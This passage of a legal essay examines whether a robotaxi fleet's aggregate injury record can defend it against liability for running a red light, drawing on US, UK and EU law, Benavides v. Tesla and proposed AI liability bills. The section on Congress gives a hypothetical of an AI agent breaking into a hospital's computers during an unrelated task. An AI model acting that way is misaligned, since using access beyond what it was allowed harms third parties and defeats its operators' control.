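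States differ over which test to use. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test and declined to require proof of an alternative design. California allows either test. Under its version of the risk-utility test, once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

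### Comparing the car with a safer version of itself

In the earlier example, the fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers overall but slightly more by running red lights. Suppose the company could add a second check that compares camera images with a map of known signals and with the movement of crossing traffic. It would cost $150 a car, or $300,000 for a fleet of 2,000, and would prevent five of the six red-light injuries. If each injury does $200,000 of harm on average, the check would prevent $1 million of harm.

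| | All injuries | Red-light injuries | Harm | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50 | 5 | $10 million | none |
| Fleet with its current software | 10 | 6 | $2 million | none |
| Fleet with the extra check | 5 | 1 | $1 million | $300,000 |

The company wants the jury to compare the first two rows, which show that its cars prevent $8 million of harm. Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the last two rows. The check would cost $300,000 and prevent another $1 million of harm, so a design without it is probably defective. The $8 million doesn't justify leaving the check out, because cars with the check would still prevent that harm.

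If the check cost $1.5 million, the same comparison would favour the company, and the pedestrian would need to propose a cheaper alternative. She must also prove that the check would have caught this particular signal. An expert might run the car's recorded camera images through the improved software to find out.

A real crash raised the same issue in March 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, write that a human driver would probably not have seen her in time either. But the car's laser sensor reportedly detected her six seconds before the impact, which was long enough to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the person in the driver's seat was watching television on her phone. The car may have done no worse than an ordinary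 driver would have, but it did much worse than the same car would have done with automatic braking on. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, so no court decided which comparison mattered.

Marchant and Bazzi see a danger in comparing an automated car with a better version of itself. Because the car's sensors can detect so much, a lawyer can argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. Manufacturers could pay more in total even as accidents fall, and the cost might delay cars that are safer than human drivers. This objection to the rule is serious, but it is mostly a reason to change the law. Under the present test, someone injured because a company left out a $150 safety check has a strong case.

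Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, quotes the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's view that the central question will be whether a human driver or a comparable automated system "could have done better under the same circumstances". The pedestrian would have a strong case under this test, because almost any attentive human would have stopped at the light. Smith compares the car with a human in the same situation, whereas the company's 80% figure compares them over all their driving.

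Geistfeld's proposal is more useful to the company. According to Choi, Geistfeld suggested in 2017 that a manufacturer might avoid liability if its vehicle was at least twice as safe as human drivers. The fleet in the example is five times as safe. But Geistfeld would still hold manufacturers strictly liable for crashes caused by programming errors, so the pedestrian could argue that failing to see an ordinary red light was such an error. Choi also cites Abraham and Rabin, who doubt that the idea of a defect is worth keeping for fully automated vehicles and propose a no-fault scheme instead. An injured person would not have to prove a defect under that scheme, so the manufacturer would gain little by showing that its design was good.

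The pedestrian may not need to show an alternative design. Section 3 of the same Restatement allows a jury to infer a defect when defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes do not fully explain it. The usual example is a new car whose brakes fail. A robotaxi that drives through a visible red light with nothing else wrong looks similar. The company would answer that all recognition software makes occasional mistakes and that a rare mistake isn't a malfunction. The fleet's miss rate at red lights would then be useful evidence, though it could also persuade jurors that something unusual had gone wrong with this car.

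### When a product breaks a safety rule

Under Section 4 of the products Restatement, a product that does not comply with an applicable product safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, because the legislature or agency has already decided what the design must include. If the product does comply, jurors may consider that but can still find it defective. Under European law, a breach also creates a presumption of defect.

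A claimant can rely on the breach of a safety rule only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of injury they suffered. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner had not provided the pens that the law required for animals on board, and the claimant's sheep were washed overboard. The claim failed because the pens were required to prevent the spread of disease, not to keep animals from drowning. For the same reason, a pedestrian hit by a car could not rely on the breach of a regulation about battery fires.

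It is less clear that section 4 covers red lights, because a traffic code regulates how drivers behave, whereas product safety regulations govern what manufacturers build. The US federal vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes and lamps and don't require software to recognise traffic signals. Some states regulate the product itself. Texas, for example, requires an automated vehicle to be capable of operating in compliance with traffic law. The pedestrian would argue that a car that drove through a red light was not capable of complying, and the company would argue that a car that stops at 999,999 red lights in a million obviously is. The safety record might matter here, provided that it measures how often the car stops at red lights and not how often it injures people.

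If section 4 does apply, it is stricter than courts usually are about technical standards. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported US decisions on standards ranging from government regulations to industry protocols and company policies. They found that compliance almost never settles a case in the defendant's favour, and that non-compliance is rarely enough for the claimant to win. Judges usually treat a standard as evidence and look closely at what the party offering it is trying to prove. They treat safety records similarly.

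### Getting a safety record before a jury

In US federal courts, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will mislead the jury, cause unfair prejudice or waste time. Most states have similar rules.

Rule 404 bars evidence of a person's character when a party offers it to show that the person acted in character on a particular occasion. A motorist can't prove that she stopped at a light by having friends testify that she is a careful driver. Rule 406, however, allows evidence of a person's habit, or of an organisation's routine practice, for the same purpose. A habit is a regular response to a specific situation. A judge might let the jury hear that the motorist had stopped at the same light every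 working morning for ten years.

These rules fit software awkwardly because Rule 404 refers to a "person", but they still help to sort the company's evidence. If the company argues that it must have been careful about signals because it is generally careful, that is the kind of argument Rule 404 is meant to exclude. A record of how its cars respond to red lights is much closer to a habit. It would be valuable if witnesses disagreed about the colour of the light, since a car that misses one red light in a million probably didn't miss this one. In the pedestrian's case, nobody disputes that the light was red and the car kept going, so the car's habit proves very little.

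The company can also offer its record as evidence that the design is safe. Manufacturers have long tried to tell juries that nobody had been hurt by a machine before, and courts have set conditions for such testimony. In *Espeaignnette v. Gene Tierney Co.* (1994), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit required the manufacturer to show that the accident-free products were substantially identical to the one in the case and that people had used them in sufficiently similar circumstances.

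In *Forrest v. Beloit* (2005), a worker had been hurt by a papermaking machine, and the jury found for the manufacturer after hearing testimony that there had been no earlier accidents. The Third Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial judge had admitted that testimony without a proper foundation. The manufacturer needed to show that the earlier machines were similar, how many there were and how much they had been used, and that it would probably have known about any accidents.

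In *Jones v. Pak-Mor* (1985), a case about refuse-collection equipment, the Arizona Supreme Court rejected a blanket ban on evidence of no prior accidents in design cases and left the decision to trial judges. It also required a factual foundation for the evidence, because a manufacturer that has heard of no accidents may have no system for hearing about them, and people may have escaped injury by luck.

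A robotaxi company could prove much more easily than these manufacturers that it would have known about accidents, because its cars record their trips. Similarity is harder to prove. Suppose the fleet has driven 50 million miles, but only 3 million of them with the software that missed the light, which the company installed just six weeks before the crash. The other 47 million miles involved a different design, at least for handling signals. Miles on motorways without traffic lights are not evidence about this defect either. A judge who followed *Forrest* might admit evidence of how many red lights the current software had encountered and how many it had missed, but exclude the 80% figure.

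Near misses matter too. If the cars had run thirty red lights without hitting anyone, the company could truthfully say its software had never before injured anyone at a traffic light. A jury that heard only this would think the design was safer than it was.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important recent trial about driving software involved a Tesla Model S that needed a human driver even with Autopilot on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving the car in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit, and was travelling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but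 it gave no warning of them and didn't engage its emergency brakes. McGee drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted that it was his job to watch the road. The human driver was legally required to stop, so Tesla could not be held responsible under the traffic code as the robotaxi company might be. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it encouraged inattention, failed to warn McGee and worked on roads Tesla had not intended it for. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla's software let drivers use it on the two-lane country road where the crash happened. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of owning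 the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot.

Tesla used a comparison with ordinary drivers to argue about causation. The plaintiffs' expert conceded that people ran the same stop sign without Autopilot and that McGee might also have crashed without it. Bloom nevertheless sent the design and warning claims to the jury, but she dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

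The plaintiffs wanted to tell the jury about other Tesla crashes. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), Judge Bloom required each crash to be substantially similar to the one at trial, not too remote in time, and valuable enough as evidence to outweigh any prejudice or confusion. She admitted three crashes. One driver had been watching a film, another was asleep, and the third was distracted for an unknown reason. Tesla pointed out that none of them had been pressing the accelerator or reaching for a dropped object, but Bloom replied that the crashes did not have to be identical. All three suggested that Tesla already knew its monitoring system did not keep drivers attentive.

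The plaintiffs had also offered a general overview of accidents from government reports and Tesla's own admissions. Bloom's order excluded this evidence because the plaintiffs had not shown that the accidents were similar enough. If claimants cannot prove a defect with an undifferentiated list of crashes, it is hard to see why a manufacturer should be able to disprove one with an undifferentiated total of safe miles.

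The known testimony about Tesla's fleet statistics at the trial came from a critic. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* lists Mendel Singer, a statistics expert, among the first witnesses. According to The Deep Dive's *Ex-Engineer Says Tesla Invented Crash Data for Autopilot*, he told jurors that nobody could verify Tesla's 2019 Vehicle Safety Report because the company had withheld the raw data. He also said that a 2023 revision had raised the crash rate for manual driving by roughly 50% but left the Autopilot figures unchanged, which he found "puzzling". Such a change makes Autopilot look better by comparison.

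Bloom did not rule in the main evidence order on whether Tesla could use such statistics in its defence, so the case is weak authority on fleet records. It does show that a company that publishes a safety record may have to defend its data before a jury. Tesla's credibility on data suffered further after the verdict when, according to Electrek, Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for wilful violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher later recovered them.

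Bloom also had to decide whether jurors could hear about Tesla's December 2023 recall, which included a software update that warned drivers more often. Federal Rule 407 generally prevents claimants from using later repairs to prove fault, so that companies aren't punished for making improvements, but claimants can use a repair to prove that a precaution was feasible. Bloom admitted the recall for that purpose because Tesla was claiming that its technology was state of the art. If the robotaxi company fixed its signal detection a month after hitting the pedestrian and then claimed that nobody could have done better at the time, the pedestrian could probably show the jury the fix.

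In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the award against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would "chill innovation, harm road safety" and encourage juries to punish manufacturers for introducing safety features (Fortune, 2025). This resembles the robotaxi company's argument about its fleet, since it weighs one crash against the benefits to everyone else on the road. Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

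Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber and its allies filed a brief in July 2026 opposing any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". NetChoice, a technology trade group that joined the brief, says the award rests on today's industry standards rather than those of 2019. This criticism concerns the alternative design, because a manufacturer can fairly say it could not have installed technology that did not yet exist. It is weaker against a feature that was feasible in 2019 but few companies offered.

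### Design trade-offs

A company's overall record is much more useful when the proposed alternative would make something else worse. Suppose the extra check in the earlier example prevents five red-light injuries but makes the cars brake hard whenever they cannot reliably identify a signal. If the braking leads to seven new injuries in rear-end collisions, the total would be twelve injuries with the check and ten without it. Under the official commentary on section 2, an alternative that would have prevented the claimant's injury is still not good enough if it would have introduced equal or greater dangers.

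The company would have to present evidence comparing the two versions of its software. It could run both through the same recorded trips, or install the new version in some cars and count collisions of every kind. The jury is deciding whether the change would have made the product safer overall, so the right measure for this comparison is the total number of injuries, and the figure for human drivers would still be irrelevant.

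Even good evidence about a design's safety trade-offs may not persuade a jury. In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a police officer was badly injured when his patrol car slid sideways into a steel pole. He argued that the car should have had a more rigid frame along its sides. Chrysler answered that its flexible body absorbed the impact and protected people better in most collisions. The jury found for the officer, and the Third Circuit upheld the judgment. The judges worried that another jury might find a rigid car defective after a different kind of crash, leaving manufacturers liable whichever design they chose.

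A robotaxi company faces the same risk each time it adjusts how cautiously its cars brake. This is probably the best argument for letting jurors see data on the whole design, because they will otherwise hear a lot about the injured claimant and nothing about the people the current design protected.

### Punitive damages

A good record may also help reduce punitive damages, because courts reviewing them give the most weight to how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was. Before the *Benavides* trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained that claimants may use harm to other people to show that the conduct put the general public at substantial risk. It seems only fair to let a defendant answer with evidence that the risk was small.

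The evidence must still concern the conduct that hurt the claimant. Bloom quoted the US Supreme Court's statement that a defendant should not be punished for being "an unsavory individual or business". Likewise, good conduct unrelated to the injury should not excuse a defendant. If the robotaxi company's managers knew that their cars missed red lights and rejected a $150 check to save money, they can't excuse this by pointing out that the cars never drive drunk. If they had found only one missed light in ten million and were already working on a fix, the record would be good evidence that they had not consciously disregarded people's safety.

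Tesla's supporters have made punitive damages a main issue in the appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting the company, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury blamed the driver for most of the accident (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Failing that, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, which on Tesla's $42.6 million share would be about $128 million. They say excessive punitive awards hold back innovations that benefit society.

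In 2020, Marchant and Bazzi predicted that jurors would award punitive damages against makers of automated vehicles more often, and in larger amounts, than in earlier car cases. They thought jurors would be harsh towards an unfamiliar technology that hurt people even though its makers claimed it would improve safety.

### Different rules for different AI harms

A safety record may matter less in suits over uses of AI other than robotaxis. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue against a single liability rule for all AI. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat every system as a product, to treat every system as a service subject to negligence law, or to give all of them immunity like that of online platforms under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a scheme created by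 legislation, depending on the use and the type of harm.

They also argue that courts can deal with AI even when nobody can see how it reached a decision. A court can judge whether a company's conduct was reasonable, or whether a product's design was defective, without knowing what went on inside the software. The pedestrian, for example, could prove that the $150 check would have stopped the car, without having to explain why the original software missed the light. Self-driving cars and chatbots are, in their view, among the first cases that courts can handle this way, although judges are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

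Abraham and Sharkey list defamation and invasion of privacy among the existing claims that could cover AI harms. Aggregate figures matter little in such claims. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named man is a convicted thief, the developer can't defend the statement by proving that the chatbot makes fewer false accusations than newspapers.

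## Statutes that set the level of compliance for automated systems

Judges mostly have to apply a safety rule as the legislature wrote it, but the legislature can decide how much compliance to require. It can require compliance every time, or set an acceptable average or rate, so that one failure does not put a company in breach. Legislatures have done both, and some recent automated vehicle laws combine them.

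### A law about averages

The US fuel economy statute that Congress passed in 1975 requires the cars a manufacturer makes for each model year to meet a target for average miles per gallon. The target now depends on the sizes of the cars. Suppose half of a company's cars are small and get 50 miles per gallon, and the other half are large and get 25. Over 100 miles, a small car burns two gallons and a large one burns four. Together they use six gallons to cover 200 miles, so the fleet averages 33.3 miles per gallon. If the company's target is 33, it complies even though half of its cars get only 25.

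None of the large cars is a breach on its own, because the duty falls on the manufacturer and covers a year's production. A manufacturer that beats its target earns credits, which it can use in other years or sell to a rival.

Averaging makes sense for fuel economy because Congress wanted the country to use less oil, and a gallon saved by a small car fully offsets an extra gallon burned by a large one. Injuries do not offset each other this way. The pedestrian's leg is still broken even though the robotaxi fleet spared forty other people. Fuel economy law shows that a legislature can choose an average if it says so, but it gives a court no reason to read an average into a traffic code that requires a stop at each red light.

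Besides setting a fleet average for fuel economy, Congress imposes a separate "gas guzzler" tax on each car that does less than 22.5 miles per gallon, however economical the manufacturer's other models are. The effect of a standard also depends on its penalty. In 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing the fleet average to zero, so manufacturers are still required to meet it but pay no fine if they don't.

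### Who breaks the law when software drives

California's vehicle code requires a "driver" facing a steady red signal to stop, and defines a driver as a person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle. An empty robotaxi has no such person. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. Land Line's *Driverless vehicle dodges ticket* (2025) notes that the incident may have been the department's first of this kind and that more will probably follow.

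Parking tickets never had this problem, because an officer can leave one on an empty car and the registered owner has to pay. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that Waymo received 4,178 parking citations in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026. One short stretch of road near Pier 39 accounted for 577 of them. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo pays through a city programme for fleets and says it is working to improve its parking. The city charges for every violation, however safely the cars drive, but when the fines are this small, a company may treat them as an ordinary business cost rather than a reason to stop.

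States have tried several ways of identifying the violator in moving offences. Texas's 2017 law treats the owner of the automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives the vehicle, as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*, a copy of a 2024 statute, gives California's definition of "operator". If nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator is the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. A "person" in the vehicle code can be a corporation, so this could well mean the robotaxi company. But the red-light rule still refers to a driver, and some scholars would solve this problem by making the software itself a "computer driver" whose maker is responsible for it.

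### California's notices of noncompliance

AB 1777 created the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which a police officer may issue on seeing an alleged traffic violation. The notice gives the violation, the date, time and place, and the car's number plate. The provision, reproduced in full in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, refers to a violation "by an autonomous vehicle" without saying who the driver is. It makes the manufacturer responsible for passing the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

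Notices of autonomous vehicle noncompliance began in California on July 1, 2026. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer can tell the car's remote operator about the notice and then leave it with the registration and insurance papers inside the car. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV. An officer who reasonably believes that the car's driving created a danger of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. A manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit or have it restricted.

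The consequences of the violation itself are much less clear. A human driver who runs a red light faces a fine and may lose her licence after enough offences. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a June 2026 legislative hearing, found no specified penalties for a notice and no clear account of what the DMV would do with one. It also noted that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on manufacturers to report notices against themselves. It was unclear how an officer could check that a company had done so.

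So a company can face a firmer penalty for failing to forward the notice than for running the light. The DMV told the Los Angeles Times, in a report carried by the Miami Herald (2026), that the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour. The main purpose of the system is probably to get that correction made. A fine might persuade a human driver to pay more attention, but a robotaxi's behaviour changes only when engineers change the software, which they can do for the whole fleet at once.

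The DMV can do more if it thinks violations show a wider problem. Before 2026 its only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists milder ones, such as limiting a fleet's size or the places, speeds and weather in which it may operate. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. To have a restriction lifted, a manufacturer must submit data showing how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the restriction. A low overall injury rate would not meet this requirement if the deficiency was missed red lights.

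Manufacturers must now report their total miles, so the DMV could eventually calculate how many notices each company receives per million miles. This rate would understate violations, because officers can issue notices only for what they see, and it would rise if police watched more closely. But it would measure lawbreaking directly, which the company's 80% figure does not. Under section 38752, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute it. California thus records individual violations without treating any one of them as proof that the whole fleet is dangerous.

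Some of the new rules would make no sense for a human driver. In an emergency, local officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area, and the company must direct them to leave within two minutes. Its staff must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. California will also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). The 30-minute allowance applies to each incident separately, so a company could not use a hundred quick departures to make up for one car that blocked a fire engine for an hour.

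### The notice and the pedestrian's suit

A notice would help the pedestrian as a record of what the officer saw, but section 38752 does not make it proof of negligence. Her stronger argument relies on the breach itself and the presumption it creates under California's Evidence Code. The clause saying that a notice does not make a car presumptively unsafe does not change that presumption.

The company's best reply is that it was not the driver and so did not violate a statute addressed to drivers. If a court agreed, the pedestrian would lose the presumption and have to prove ordinary negligence. That would be strange, because a taxi firm would be worse off for employing a careless human than for using software that made the same mistake. A court could avoid this result by relying on the definition of "operator" or by reading "driver" in light of the legislature's decision to allow driverless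 cars. The company's argument would be harder to make under Texas's wording.

Since January 2026, another California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously" caused the harm. The robotaxi company therefore cannot tell the jury that nobody at the company is to blame because the car drove through the light on its own.

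Under AB 316, the company can't use the lack of a human driver as an excuse, but the statute doesn't make the company liable automatically. It preserves other defences, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The company could still argue that it tested its signal detection carefully, or that the pedestrian ran out from behind a van. It could also offer its safety record, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence.

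### Britain's acceptable risk of breaking the law

The British Parliament has gone further than California towards accepting some lawbreaking by self-driving vehicles. The transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can be used as a self-driving vehicle on British roads, and can do so only if it is capable of travelling "safely" and "legally". Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels legally if it does so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

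A vehicle can therefore qualify even if it is expected to break the law occasionally. The robotaxi fleet that misses one red light in a million would run about 73 red lights a year. If the law required perfect compliance, the government could never authorise the fleet. Under section 1, the government has to decide whether 73 is acceptably few, and the section sets no numerical limit. By contrast, California asks manufacturers to certify that their cars are capable of complying with all the rules of the road. Read literally, that is stricter, although a car can be capable of obeying a rule it sometimes breaks.

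Section 1 also tests safety and legality separately, and a vehicle must pass both tests. It travels safely if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard". A fleet that injures very few people could still fail because its cars run too many red lights or drive in too many bus lanes. So although the statute allows a little lawbreaking, a good injury record does not make up for a bad legal one.

The definition governs only authorisation, so a vehicle with an acceptably low risk of committing infractions still commits one when it runs a red light. The infraction matters because the government is supposed to keep monitoring vehicles after authorising them, and repeated infractions may show that the risk is higher than it seemed.

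The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in a position to take control while the car drives itself. That person generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. Responsibility moves to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the conditions for authorisation. The transport secretary can order the company to correct a failure, require it to make amends to those affected, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving the government false safety information or withholding relevant information can be a crime, so a company risks prosecution if it leaves failures out of its safety record.

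In Britain, the injured pedestrian could claim compensation separately under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The pedestrian would not have to show that the company was careless or that its cars ran an unacceptable number of red lights. The fleet's good record could not reduce her award, though her own carelessness could. This makes a tolerant authorisation rule easier to defend, because the people hurt by the remaining errors do not bear the financial cost.

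### How safe is safe enough?

The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles, which Parliament can reject. Under section 2 of the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than it would be without them.

The second aim resembles what engineers and ethicists call a positive risk balance, the requirement that an automated system cause less harm overall than people doing the same task. The robotaxi company's 80% figure is the right sort of evidence for it. The first aim is more demanding because it leaves the worst drivers out of the comparison. Suppose that drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers drove half of the human miles and caused thirty of the fifty injuries. Careful drivers then caused the other twenty, a rate that would produce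 forty injuries over the full distance. The fleet's ten injuries would still be far fewer. A fleet that caused forty-five would be safer than human drivers as a whole but less safe than the careful ones.

The government asked for evidence on the principles between June and September 2025, including how to describe the standard and how to measure a vehicle's performance. It then consulted on a draft. The consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, makes the statement central to a system that also includes continuing checks on safety data and independent investigation of incidents. The statement may still not settle the question of red lights. Section 1 requires the transport secretary to have particular regard to it when judging whether a vehicle can travel "autonomously and safely", but does not mention "legally" there. Somebody will have to decide separately how many infractions are too many.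 The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### Europe's presumption of a defect

The European Union's revised product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. Two identical robotaxis could therefore fall under different rules if one entered service in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. A substantially modified product can count as a new one, so a big enough software update might bring the older car under the new rules.

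Article 10 makes it easier for a claimant to prove that a product was defective. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law, and that the requirement was meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. The judges in the case of the drowned sheep applied a condition similar to the second one. A court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, or if the defendant fails to hand over evidence that the court ordered.

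The pedestrian would say that driving through a plainly visible red light was an obvious malfunction. She might also cite a breach of the EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, which requires the driving system to follow traffic rules. The company would answer that a system with one error in a million meets this requirement, and it would say the same about Texas's similar one.

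The same regulation contains an aggregate standard, which requires manufacturers to set criteria for how much risk may remain. It gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, or one death in 300 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Meeting this target would not excuse a car's failure to follow a traffic rule, because both requirements apply.

The manufacturer may rebut the presumption by disproving the facts it rests on, for example by proving that the light was green or that the requirement was meant to prevent some other danger. It can also accept that there was a breach and try to prove that the product was still not defective. Separately, it can contest causation, since it is not liable for a defect that did not cause the injury.

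The wording of Article 7 makes it difficult to use an overall safety record to prove that a product was not defective despite the breach. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect "or that is required under Union or national law". If the car lacked a safety feature that the law required, it is hard to see how fewer crashes elsewhere could change that. The manufacturer would do better to use test results and recordings from the junction to show that this car did comply. Statistics are more likely to help on causation, but only if they compare the same car with and without the missing feature.

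The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) spoke with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. Product liability law addresses some of these problems, but someone harmed by the careless use of a product without a defect must still rely mainly on national law.

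### Outright bans

Under some rules in the EU's AI Act, no rate of violation is acceptable. Article 5 bans certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. The EU has since added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. A developer could not defend such an app by showing that it produced fewer of these pictures than people do with ordinary photo editors, because legislators decided that nobody should offer this kind of product, whatever its error rate.

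A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, authorities consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately. Good conduct can therefore reduce the fine, but it doesn't make the practice legal.

The AI Act takes another approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. It allows these systems but requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act leaves most vehicle safety to separate legislation, but if the same test applied to the robotaxi, the company would have to show that the risk was acceptable at red lights as well as overall. An amendment in July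 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets large developers of the most powerful AI models write part of the rule that binds them. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

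Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outside experts test, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. It has nine models tested but releases the tenth untested, and the tenth turns out to be harmless. The developer has still broken its framework. The nine tests and the lack of harm might lead the attorney general to seek a small penalty or take no action, but they aren't a defence.

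The result could be different if the developer had promised only to test models "where appropriate". Companies have a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. They can also change the framework later if they publish the new version with their reasons. SB 53 limits this freedom by requiring the framework to cover particular subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. But it doesn't set a common level of safety, so two developers could do the same thing and only one would be in breach, because only one had promised not to do it.

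### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, settling that they count as products in such cases. Its rules on compliance and noncompliance closely follow section 4 of the products Restatement. An AI system that broke an applicable safety rule would therefore be defective even if its developer had an excellent overall record, although the claimant would still have to show that the defect caused her injury.

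This would matter more for AI systems already subject to detailed safety rules. Few such rules apply to chatbots, and Congress may not add many. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three recent proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. If Congress passed it together with the AI LEAD Act, claimants would have a strong rule about noncompliance, but AI developers would have few safety rules to comply with.

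Another of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated task, the hospital could claim against the developer. Liability seems to depend on what the model did to that victim, which would leave little room for evidence about how many other tasks it completed safely. The final wording could change this, for instance by adding a defence of reasonable care. The proposal would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

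Trahan's separate liability proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer in early December 2026, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

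## Arguments for and against judging AI by its injury rate

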